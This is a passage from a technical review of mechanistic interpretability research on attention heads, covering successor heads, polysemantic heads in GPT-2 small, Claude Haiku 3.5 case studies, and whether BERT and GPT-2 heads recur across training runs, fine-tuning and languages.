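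This test measures what a head writes and ignores where it attends, which is the reverse of the usual test for induction heads. A head that passes will promote "Tuesday" if it attends to "Monday", but the test doesn't show when the head attends to "Monday". Numerals make up 200 of the 294 items in the basic list, so a head could pass largely on them.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. These heads are common but not universal: GPT-2 small has one, but GPT-2 large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, the strongest successor head, L12H0, scored eight times as high as the next head. Unlike with induction heads, Gould's team saw no sudden change during training when successor heads appeared.

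The different series seem to share a representation of position. Gould's team examined the output of Pythia-1.4B's first feed-forward network with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features. One feature was active for numbers ending in 2, such as "2", "32" and "172", and also corresponded to "second" and "February". A separate classifier trained only on numerals found the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens from other series.

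Changing these features can change the head's output. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head promoted "eighth", as it would for "seventh". Such edits worked for 89% of the numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% of months when the new digit was at least as large as the old one. They mostly failed when it was smaller, because the head promotes later items in a series more than earlier ones. The features also failed to control the head's output for days and letters, so they explain only part of the mechanism.

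To see what L12H0 does in practice, Gould's team ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages from the Pile, the collection of texts used to train it. They replaced the head's direct effect with an average and looked at the tokens that became harder to predict. They sorted these cases with simple rules:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Next item in a series | "14- and" is followed by "15" |
| Acronym | "Microsoft Test Manager (" is followed by "MT" |
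| Later item in a series | The head attends to "first" and the next token is "third" |
| Copying | The next token has already occurred and the head attends to it |

Predicting the next item in a series accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. Acronyms, later items and copying together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four categories. With resample ablation, the share for the next item was 33%, and the other three categories had 10% or 11% each.

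Most of L12H0's benefit therefore comes from something other than finding the next item. However, in all 64 passages where the next token continued a numbered list, L12H0 raised the correct token's score more than any other head did. The name "successor head" thus fits L12H0's role in continuing lists in Pythia-1.4B, but is a poor summary of everything the head does. These percentages come from one Pythia head, and GPT-2 small's successor head may have a different mix of functions.

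### An inspection of all 144 heads

Researchers chose to study L10H7 and L12H0 because each showed a particular behaviour. In 2024, researchers tried to avoid selecting heads this way by inspecting every head in GPT-2 small. They again used sparse autoencoders, this time trained on the outputs of attention layers.

Before W_O is applied, each head's mixture of values is a vector of 64 numbers. The researchers joined the twelve vectors in a layer into one vector of 768 numbers and trained an autoencoder to rebuild it. Each feature the autoencoder learns is a direction in this 768-dimensional space, so it can be cut into twelve slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For example, a feature whose slice has length 0.9 for head 9 and 0.1 for every other head belongs mainly to head 9.

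For each head, they took the ten features with the longest slices. They looked at the passages that activated each feature most, the tokens the head was attending to and the words whose scores the feature raised. An annotator then noted whether the ten features had anything in common. Some heads gave a clear answer:

| Head | Common theme | Features that fit |
|---|---|---|
| L1H5 | Items in a series, or pairs | 10 of 10 |
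| L4H11 | Previous token | 10 of 10 |
| L6H9 | Induction | 10 of 10 |
| L8H1 | Copying prepositions such as "with" and "from" | 10 of 10 |
| L11H4 | Copying a single letter | 9 of 10 |
| L3H0 | Repeated tokens | 8 of 10 |
| L7H9 | Reasons and justifications, such as "just because" | 8 of 10 |

The results for L4H11, L6H9 and L3H0 match the roles researchers had already found using repeated tokens or names. The annotator mostly didn't know which heads had known roles, so the match is good evidence that the method can detect real functions. But it missed one of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6, where the features were hardest to interpret. Some heads from the indirect-object circuit also showed no sign of their role there, possibly because that role is a small part of what they do. For example, L10H6, a backup name mover, had features for official titles, and L10H10, another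 backup, had features for completing words with capital letters.

Heads in the first four layers mostly had features for single words, pairs of words and short phrases. Features became more abstract up to layer 9 and less abstract after that. For example, one layer 9 head's features included actions related to eyes.

The annotator judged that few heads had a single theme:

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of 144 (%) |
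|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7 |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6 |
| In exactly two categories | 4 | 2.8 |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9 |

The researchers concluded that over 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. Such heads are called polysemantic.

The researchers used ablation to check one case, L10H2, which had features for copying integers and for completing web addresses. One set of prompts repeated a noun and a digit after some filler text, so the model had to recall the digit. The other set contained shortened web addresses with random endings. They set the output of each head in layer 10 to zero in turn, and removing L10H2 raised the loss clearly more than removing any other head in the layer on both sets. L10H2 is also a backup name mover, so it has at least three documented behaviours, although copying a name and copying a digit might be the same one.

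### How many heads do several things?

Looking at only ten features per head makes single-purpose heads look more common than they are. A head could have ten related features at the top of its list and an unrelated one in eleventh place. This limit weakens the case for the 14 single-purpose heads more than the claim about the other 130, because looking at more features would not remove the variety the annotator had already seen in those heads.

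Other sources of error could make that claim too strong. Suppose a head has one function, but the annotator has a 10% chance of misreading each feature. All ten features will then look related only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Annotators can easily misread features because they judge them from a few passages. The length of a slice is also only a rough guide to a head's contribution. The researchers considered it less accurate than measuring how much of a feature's variation comes from the head, and the two methods ranked the top features for L8H5 differently.

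The count also depends on how broadly one defines a function. All ten of L5H10's features respond to the subject of a passage and raise the scores of related words. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but acknowledged that one could call it a general context head with one function. Likewise, someone who saw L10H7 suppress names, company names and drug names might list three functions before noticing that all three are copy suppression.

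A list of features doesn't show how much each one matters. A head with one dominant function and nine rare ones would count as polysemantic, as would a head with ten equally important functions. The inspection makes it likely that most heads in GPT-2 small contribute to more than one recognisable behaviour, but it doesn't establish that over 90% lack a single main role. The researchers also ablated other heads, but the results were less clear than for L10H2, partly because their initial descriptions were too broad. For example, they had described one head as handling succession when it handled only integers.

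A head is better suited to doing several things than a single feed-forward neuron is. A neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it responds to both years and fruit, its output alone doesn't show later components which was present. A head in GPT-2 can write in up to 64 independent directions, so it can put information about years in one direction and fruit in another, and later components can use each separately.

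### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a tool for studying heads on varied text and applies it to the company's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows the passages on which a head attends most strongly. It can also split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. The case studies include a head that does several unrelated things and one whose original label was too narrow.

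In the early layers, induction heads mostly matched identical tokens. In the middle layers, some matched tokens that were only similar in some respect, which Luger and colleagues call fuzzy induction. In a rhyming poem, one such head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" by matching features for the vowel sound, then copied the line break. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The QK circuit did the fuzzy matching, while the OV circuit copied whatever the head attended to, as in ordinary induction.

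Earlier work had identified another head as part of a mechanism that measures the width of a line of text. On a wide range of text, it turned out to do three things:

- attend from a line break to the previous line break, which helps measure the line;
- attend from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability";
- attend from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1, as from "776" to "1" in "1776".

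Different tokens could still produce the same internal signal, so the researchers also compared the head's queries, keys and outputs in the three cases. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each comparison. This is evidence that the behaviours are distinct, but the researchers didn't split the head into three parts and show that the parts together reproduce the whole head.

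Even with years, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986 when the team tried every year in a fixed sentence. Neither the example passages nor the feature scores had revealed this limit.

A head known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions gave the opposite result. None of the passages on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In one passage it helped label the sentiment of a text, and in another it tracked which of two people was speaking. In the cases the team examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Its key weights also brought the feature for "correct answer" close to features for other kinds of relevant content, although these features were nearly at right angles in the residual stream. When the team made the same comparison for the head with three behaviours, starting from a year feature, they found only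 other year features close to it.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general purpose, but they examined only a handful of passages in detail. Their description, "relevant content", can fit almost any example of copying, so it is too vague to predict where the head will attend in a new passage. Copy suppression is a stronger generalisation because it predicts which token L10H7 will attend to and which score it will lower.

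The fourth head passed its test, but the test left most of its behaviour unexplained. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and described them all as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights were consistent with this result, as the country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to those of other cities (0.01).

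On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the passages that activated the head most were not about places, and others mentioned only places from a single region. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits the idea that the head links a place to something that doesn't belong with it, though the two tokens alone could not have shown this. The team therefore regards the mechanism as part of what the head does with places.

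### Comparing a head with its own average

Reading passages one at a time is slow, and the most active passages may be unusual. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compared each head with a prediction based on its own average behaviour. The prediction uses which tokens are present but ignores their order. If no token occurs twice, it is

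prediction = Σₜ [a(s, t) / Σᵤ a(s, u)] v(t)

Here s is the current token, and t and u run over the tokens the head can attend to. The number a(s, t) is the average attention from s to t across many texts in which both occur, and v(t) is the average vector the head reads from t. Suppose the averages at "sat" in "The cat sat" are 0.30 for "The", 0.20 for "cat" and 0.10 for "sat". Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives predicted weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

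The deviation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the head's actual output and this prediction, so it is 0 when the two point in the same direction. The researchers estimated the averages from about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText. They kept separate averages only for the 1,000 most common tokens, which cover about two thirds of the text.

Induction heads deviate very little on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, their deviations were in the lowest third of all heads. When a passage of real text was followed by an exact copy, L5H1, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 had the four largest increases of all heads, between 0.48 and 0.64. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 208 heads, L15H0 had the highest induction score, 0.94, but its deviation on ordinary text was 0.070, which ranked 203rd.

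Induction heads are nearly inactive on generic text in the sense that their output deviates little from its average, which need not be zero. An induction head that attends to the first token whenever it finds nothing to repeat will do much the same thing at most positions, so its output there will be close to its average. A researcher could easily overlook such a head by studying only ordinary text, but would overestimate how often it copies by studying only repeated tokens.

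Adler and colleagues also ranked the heads by a second measure, with different results. They averaged a head's output for each current token over many contexts, removed the part common to all tokens, and compared what remained with the prediction. By this measure L15H0 ranked third in Gemma. Probably most of its output is a constant that the average predicts well, while the small part that varies from token to token is much harder to predict.

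The second measure put these heads in GPT-2 small's top twenty:

| Group | Heads |
|---|---|
| Carry information about position | L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10, L2H7 |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9, L7H10 |
| Name movers and backups | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0, L10H6, L10H10 |
| Move other content | L5H2, L6H8, L8H3, L9H8 |
| Uncertain | L0H11, L6H2, L9H4 |

The ranking was almost identical on two halves of the text (rank correlation 0.999), so it isn't an accident of the sample. Some labels are better supported than others. For L9H8, the team took the eight passages where the output deviated most from the average and decoded the part that the average didn't predict. In all eight, the result was words about the document's topic, such as baseball terms in a sports report. Producing topic words is a plausible role for the head, but eight extreme cases don't show what it usually does.

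The evidence for the five position heads is stronger because it includes an intervention. These heads write the current position into new directions of the residual stream, even though GPT-2 already adds a position vector at the start. Removing what they wrote in these directions raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 for removing the same directions from the outputs of other heads in layer 1. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats. No earlier test with names or repeated tokens had identified this role.

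A head with a low deviation can also be useful. L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0, the three duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit, were among the fifteen lowest heads by the second measure. They attend to tokens identical to the current one, and a head's average captures that rule well. The fifteen also included four heads that Adler and colleagues call previous-token heads. Adler and colleagues say this is because these heads always attend one position back, which is too strong. On repeated random tokens, the four gave the previous token only 18% to 33% of their attention, and L4H11, the clearest previous-token head, was not among them.

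On few-shot prompts, four of the fifteen lowest heads in Gemma produce outputs that differ strongly from their averages. So heads that look almost entirely routine on web text can behave quite differently when the prompt contains a task.

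## Whether BERT's heads recur across training runs, fine-tuning and languages

Most findings about individual BERT heads, including those of Clark and colleagues, come from one set of trained weights. BERT-large, like BERT-base, has an accurate direct-object head, but the two models differ in size as well as random seed. To test whether heads recur across training runs, researchers need several models with the same design and training data but different random seeds.

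### Twenty-five BERTs

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT-base models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They trained each model for two million steps. For each of five runs, they also released 28 versions of the model saved during training.

The MultiBERTs team wanted to separate claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. A result from a single BERT might be due to BERT's design and data or to chance in one training run. On most tasks, the original BERT's score falls within the range of the 25 new models, but it beats all of them at recognising duplicate questions and does worse than all of them on a question-answering test. The team could not reproduce the original training exactly, partly because the original dataset was unavailable, so differences between the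 original BERT and the MultiBERTs may come from the training set-up. Differences among the 25 models come from the random seed.

The team also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical method for such comparisons. Suppose a researcher measured the accuracy of the best direct-object head in each of the 25 models. The method would draw 25 models at random, allowing repeats, draw test sentences in the same way, and calculate the average accuracy. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on which models and sentences were used. With only one BERT, the researcher can redraw only the sentences, so the margin of error doesn't cover differences between training runs.

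No published study appears to have repeated Clark's head-by-head table across the 25 MultiBERTs, so it is unknown how many of them have a head like 8-10, or whether such heads tend to be in the same layer. The existing studies compare whole layers or combine the scores of many heads. Repeating the table would require labelled sentences and the models that Sellam's team released, but no new training.

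### Comparing whole layers

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, compared the 25 models layer by layer. For each text, they averaged a layer's vectors over all the tokens. They then trained a small network to convert one model's averages into another's, and measured the remaining distance between the converted averages and the actual ones.

The conversion can be any invertible function, meaning one that can be undone. In each step, the network that performs it leaves part of the vector unchanged and uses that part to calculate how to rescale and shift the rest. It can therefore correct for much more than a different numbering of heads or a rotation of the residual stream.

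After this alignment, the models were similar in layers 1 to 6, with distances of about 0.02. The distance rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 across layers 7 to 12. The distance between attention weights was only 0.0002 to 0.0004 in every layer, and Ren and colleagues concluded that hidden states interact in very similar ways across all the BERTs.

This comparison between hidden states and attention weights is weaker than it looks, because the distance depends on the size of the values. Attention weights average only 0.01 in a 100-token text. Weights of 0.008 and 0.010 differ by 0.002, while hidden-state values of 0.8 and 1.0 differ by 0.2, although both differences are 20% of the larger value. The paper also describes the attention weights both as interactions between hidden states and as weight matrices, so it is unclear whether the team compared attention patterns or the parameters that produce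 them.

Two models can have a distance of zero without having matching heads. Suppose model A has two heads that write the numbers a and b, and model B has two heads that write a + b and a − b. If A's heads write 3 and 1, B's write 4 and 2. An invertible function converts one pair into the other, but neither of B's heads does the same thing as either of A's. Ren's team reported no results for individual heads.

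A small distance doesn't guarantee that two models work alike, either. Ren's team took pairs of BERTs fine-tuned on the same task, converted the last-layer vectors of one and inserted them into the other. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 76% with the invertible network and 30% with a network that did not have to be invertible, even though the second network had produced the smaller distance.

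*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) uses a more constrained method to match two MultiBERTs, which are BERT models trained from different random seeds. It multiplies each model's parameter vectors by that model's own token vectors to give each parameter vector a list of scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. Both models share a vocabulary, so these lists are comparable even if the two residual streams are rotated differently. Parameters from a given layer of one model tended to correlate best with those from the same layer of the other. This suggests that BERT's functions stay at fairly stable depths across seeds, but the comparison matched whole layers rather than individual heads.

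### When grammatical attention appears in training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, come closest to repeating Clark's analysis on many models. They chose the best head for each grammatical relation, used it to predict the parent of every word with that relation, and combined the results into one accuracy score per model. They called the tendency of heads to specialise in particular relations "syntactic attention structure".

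They calculated this score for all 25 MultiBERTs but did not name the heads or give their accuracy on each relation. Two models can have the same score with quite different heads. If objects and subjects were equally common, a model with 85% accuracy on objects and 60% on subjects would score the same as one with 70% on objects and 75% on subjects.

Across the 25 models, the score did not correlate with how well a model predicted masked words or with its accuracy on BLiMP. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The lack of correlation is a reason to doubt that better grammatical attention makes a better model. However, if all 25 models had similar scores, a correlation would be hard to detect even if one existed.

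To see when the heads appear, Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base with three seeds. In every run, the attention score rose abruptly and then levelled off, while the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP improved sharply soon afterwards. The attention score rose at a similar point in each run, but was steadier afterwards in some runs than in others. The five MultiBERTs with versions saved during training are consistent with this, but their scores had already levelled off by the first saved version, at 20,000 steps, so they can't show how sudden the rise was.

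Chen's team then changed the training to test whether grammatical attention causes the later improvement. They added a term to the loss for every pair of grammatically linked words:

loss = masked-word loss + λ × Σ (highest weight any head gives from one word to the other + highest weight in the opposite direction)

If the highest weight from "cake" to "ate" is 0.8 and the highest in the opposite direction is 0.3, the pair adds 1.1λ to the loss. A positive λ penalises grammatical attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

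| Grammatical attention | Masked-word loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the team trained each model further. Encouraging grammatical attention throughout training left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made the other two measures much worse, so more grammatical attention isn't always better for BERT.

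Chen and colleagues concluded that BERT needs this attention to learn complex grammar, but the results support a weaker claim. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed model kept 17 of the 24 percentage points by which the normal model beats chance. Chen's team acknowledged that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar.

Linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty may also discourage attention to nearby words in general. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, which could explain some of the loss in accuracy. However, when the team shifted the point at which grammatical attention appeared, the improvement on BLiMP still followed it. This makes a connection between the two more likely, although the cause of the improvement could be something closely associated with grammatical attention.

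Briefly suppressing grammatical attention slightly lowered the masked-word loss, but the advantage faded with longer training. When suppression lasted well beyond about 6,000 steps, the abrupt rise in grammatical attention never came, even after the team removed the penalty. BERT's grammatical heads thus form reliably under normal training, but a temporary change early in training can prevent them from forming.

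### How much text the heads need

Chen's team used three seeds, all trained on plenty of text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, varied the amount of text. They trained a smaller BERT, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They used five seeds for each set size, which changed the starting weights, data order and dropout. For each run, they analysed the saved version that best predicted masked words in new text.

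Models trained on small sets began to memorise them early and did not develop grammatical attention. As the sets grew, the attention score rose sharply over a narrow range of sizes, where the five seeds also disagreed most. Whether a run develops grammatical heads may therefore depend on the random seed in this range, but much less with larger sets. Even the largest set was less than 1% of the roughly 9 million sequences available, so a full-sized training run is probably well beyond this range, although a larger model could need more text.

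The main score is less informative about specialised heads than Chen's, because it uses the single head that finds the most parents across all relations, and no single head in the original BERT came close to parsing whole sentences. Catteau and colleagues also scored four common relations separately, using the best head for each, and all four scores rose at about the same dataset size. These scores don't subtract the score a fixed-offset rule would get, so heads that learned to attend to a neighbouring word could account for part of the rise in relations such as determiners and noun compounds.

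Catteau's team also mathematically analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. That token can carry several features of different strengths. With too little data, no head picks out a particular feature. Above a critical amount, different heads begin to respond to different features, starting with the strongest. The analysis therefore predicts that specialised heads appear one after another as the data grows, but the four relations in BERT appeared together. The four may be too similar in strength to separate, or the simplified task may leave out something important about language.

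One version of the simplified layer also has an intermediate stage in which the heads differ only because they have fitted accidental details of the training data. So two heads with different attention patterns don't necessarily have different useful roles.

### Which heads survive pruning after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning keeps BERT's head numbers, so researchers can compare fine-tuned models without matching heads first. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned one BERT-base model on nine language-understanding tasks, with five random seeds per task. The seeds changed the starting weights of the small classifier added on top of BERT.

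They then pruned each fine-tuned model, scoring the importance of its heads as Michel's team had done. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads, along with some feed-forward networks, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

The surviving heads differed a good deal between seeds. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement between several raters with the agreement expected by chance. Here the five runs are the raters, and each "rates" every head as kept or removed:

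kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of runs that both keep or both remove a head, averaged over all heads. Five runs form ten pairs. If four runs keep a head and one removes it, six of the ten pairs agree, so that head's agreement is 0.60. Chance agreement depends on how many heads survive. If half survive, two unrelated runs would agree on a head 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of the time. An average agreement of 0.60 would then give a kappa of (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

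A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Prasanna and colleagues found values from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. If half the heads survived, two runs would agree on about 58% to 66% of heads.

The heads may have kept the same roles despite the low agreement, which Prasanna's team attributed to the distribution of importance scores. At any stage of pruning, most heads had low scores, and removing any of them would have worked about equally well. If thirty heads score between 0.10 and 0.11 and the procedure has to remove fourteen, tiny differences between runs will decide which ones go. In support of this explanation, randomly chosen sets of heads and feed-forward networks mostly did about as well after retraining as the selected sets of the same size.

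Fine-tuning changed the attention patterns little, as Htut and colleagues and Kovaleva's team had found in 2019. Different fine-tuning runs of the same BERT therefore have much the same patterns, but the set of heads left after pruning varies.

The heads that survived in all five runs were not especially likely to be grammatical heads. The team trained an image classifier to sort attention patterns into types, such as attention to neighbouring words or to special tokens, and treated irregular patterns, which fitted no simple type, as the ones that might contain grammatical information. Survival in all five runs had almost no correlation (0.015) with having an irregular pattern. This test is rough because the classifier could miss grammatical heads. It might well have classed head 8-10, for example, as one that attends to special tokens, because that head so often attends to [SEP].

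### Eighteen languages, one model

Multilingual BERT has as many layers and heads as BERT-base, but Google trained it on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. For *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (2021), Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues tested all 144 heads on 18 of these languages. They used the same 1,000 sentences in every language, translated by professionals.

For each head and language, they built a full parse from the attention weights and counted the correct links, ignoring which word in each link was the parent. Head 10-8 gave the best parse in seven languages: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Polish, Russian and Swedish. (The numbering starts from one, and this head is unrelated to head 10-8 in BERT-base.) In Czech, it got 53% of the links right, while linking each word to its neighbour got 40%. Other heads were best in French, Italian and Chinese, but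 the margin was only one point, so which head was best in those languages means little.

The same head was often the best at finding a given grammatical relation across languages. The most convincing evidence is for subjects. English subjects usually come shortly before the verb, while Hindi puts the verb at the end, often with the object between it and the subject. The best fixed-offset rule finds 39% of subject links in English and only 10% in Hindi. Head 3-9 finds 60% in English and 52% in Hindi, so a fixed offset can't explain its results. The best head for direct objects, however, varied widely between languages.

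These results come from one model tested on many languages. Head 3-9 has the same weights whether the input is English or Hindi, so finding it in both is evidence that a head's role extends to other inputs. The results don't show whether another training run, such as one on Hindi alone, would produce such a head.

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned multilingual BERT to parse sentences. Parsing trains the model directly on grammatical links, unlike the tasks in earlier fine-tuning studies, and it changed the attention much more. The best head's score rose from 47% to 71% in English and from 53% to 78% in Czech, but fell slightly in Japanese and Chinese. The team measured these scores on the training sentences, so the gains on new text may be smaller.

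Fine-tuning also changed which of BERT's heads parsed best, and the new best head depended on which weights were trained. After fine-tuning, 11-10 was the best head in 11 of the 18 languages, though it had not been the best in any language before. When the team trained only the value weights and kept the rest of BERT fixed, the best head was 12-5 in 15 languages. Changing the value weights in one layer changes the input to later layers, and so where their heads attend. When the team trained only the query weights, the best head was most often 11-4.

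## Whether GPT-2's heads recur when the model is trained again

Researchers have compared individual heads between training runs for GPT-2 and similar models, but apparently not for BERT's grammatical heads. The results of four experiments from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict, mostly because the experiments measure different kinds of similarity. Previous-token heads appeared at the expected time in every run, induction heads formed in different places each time, and the number of heads needed to change a model's answer ranged from one to five.

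### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-style models from scratch in 26 configurations. Twenty-four were small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer. These varied in whether they had feed-forward networks and in which of two training algorithms they used. The team trained each small configuration 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text, changing the random seed each time. The other two configurations had GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads, and the team trained each five times on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

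Head numbers are arbitrary, so Bali and colleagues matched heads by their attention patterns. They chose one run as the reference and gave all the runs the same 100 prompts. To compare two heads on a prompt, they wrote out each attention pattern as one long list of weights and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

similarity(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√Σ Aᵢⱼ² × √Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1. As a small example, take the text "Mary met John". Head A belongs to the reference run, and heads B and C belong to the same layer of another run:

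| Attending token | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| met | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| John | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |

Heads A and C attend mainly to the previous token, and head B attends mainly to the current one. Multiplying the corresponding weights of A and B and adding the products gives 1 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.35. Each head's squared weights sum to 2.48, so the similarity is 1.35 / 2.48 = 0.54. The same calculation for A and C gives 0.99, so C is the best match for A in this run.

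Bali's team averaged the similarities over the 100 prompts, then found each reference head's best match in the same layer of every other run. A head's stability score is the average of those best-match scores. If head A's best match scored 0.99 in one run and 0.75 in another, its stability score would be 0.87.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between about 40% and 80% of the way up. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most of the best matches still came from a similar depth, though heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

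Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Two-layer models are uninformative because a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1. The team therefore compared Adam, a common algorithm for updating a model's weights, with AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward networks. It usually barely changed prediction error.

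A lab could therefore make heads more repeatable with little downside, if the score does measure repeatability. But a change that made all the heads in a layer more alike would also raise the score, because each head would then have more good matches.

Bali and colleagues also concluded that unstable heads matter more in later layers than in early ones. They removed each head by zero ablation and, within each layer, correlated the resulting damage with the heads' stability. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. In a layer of eight heads, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so this conclusion is tentative.

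### Do shared attention sinks inflate the score?

The stability score has no baseline, so we don't know how high two unrelated heads would score. In the example above, heads A and B attend to different tokens and still score 0.54. Much of this comes from the first row, which is the same in every pattern because the first token can attend only to itself. Without that row, the similarity of A and B falls to 0.24.

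The fixed first row matters less in longer prompts, which may partly explain why stability fell sharply when Bali's team lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. The team attributes the fall to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, which may also contribute.

Attention sinks can inflate the score at any prompt length. Suppose two heads each give a share w of their attention to the first token and the rest to one other token, but never the same one. In a long prompt, their similarity is about

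w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Attention to first token | Similarity of two heads that otherwise never agree |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.94 |

Bali and colleagues compared whole attention patterns, including attention to the first token. Two heads that each put 60% of their attention there would get a similarity score of 0.69 even if they had nothing else in common. That is close to the 0.70 average in the least stable layer of the 8-layer model. Inflation of this size is plausible, because heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small put 57% of their attention on the first token on average, and much smaller models also have such attention sinks.

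A match based on a sink shows that two heads are inactive at the same positions, but it reveals little about what they do when they are active. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a GPT-2 medium model, the vector the median head reads from the start token is 19.4 times smaller than the one it reads from an average token. One could reduce the influence of sinks by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it brings in, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT.

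Attention sinks probably don't explain why the middle layers score lowest. In GPT-2 small, heads in the early layers attend to the first token much less than later heads do. If the retrained models are similar, removing the sinks would lower the middle layers' scores more than the first layer's.

A better candidate is how similar the heads within a layer are. Bali's team found that heads in the early and late layers tend to resemble others in their layer, while those in the middle layers are the most distinct. If all the heads in a layer are alike, each will have a good match in another run. Subtracting the average similarity between randomly paired heads from the same layer of two runs would show how much of the dip remains.

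The matching is also lenient because several heads can match the same head in another run. If the reference run has three previous-token heads in a layer and another run has one, all three can score highly.

### Comparing heads with the residual stream

Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. They suggest that this helps explain why runs with different attention patterns make similar predictions.

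They compared the streams with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates how similar each model's stream vectors are for every pair of prompts. It then measures how closely two models' tables agree. If both models place prompt 1 near prompt 2 and far from prompt 3, their tables agree on those prompts, even if one model's stream is a rotated version of the other's.

This makes CKA reasonable for comparing residual streams, but not for judging whether streams are more stable than heads. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 are on different scales, so the larger number doesn't show greater stability. The stream also combines the output of many heads, so two models can have similar streams even if their heads divide the work differently.

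A fairer comparison would apply CKA to both each head's output and the residual stream. The residual stream may well be more stable than the heads, but the published figures don't establish this.

### How many heads it takes to change the answer

Heads with similar attention patterns may affect the output differently. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training runs by intervening on their heads, using sentences like those Wang and colleagues used to trace the indirect-object circuit.

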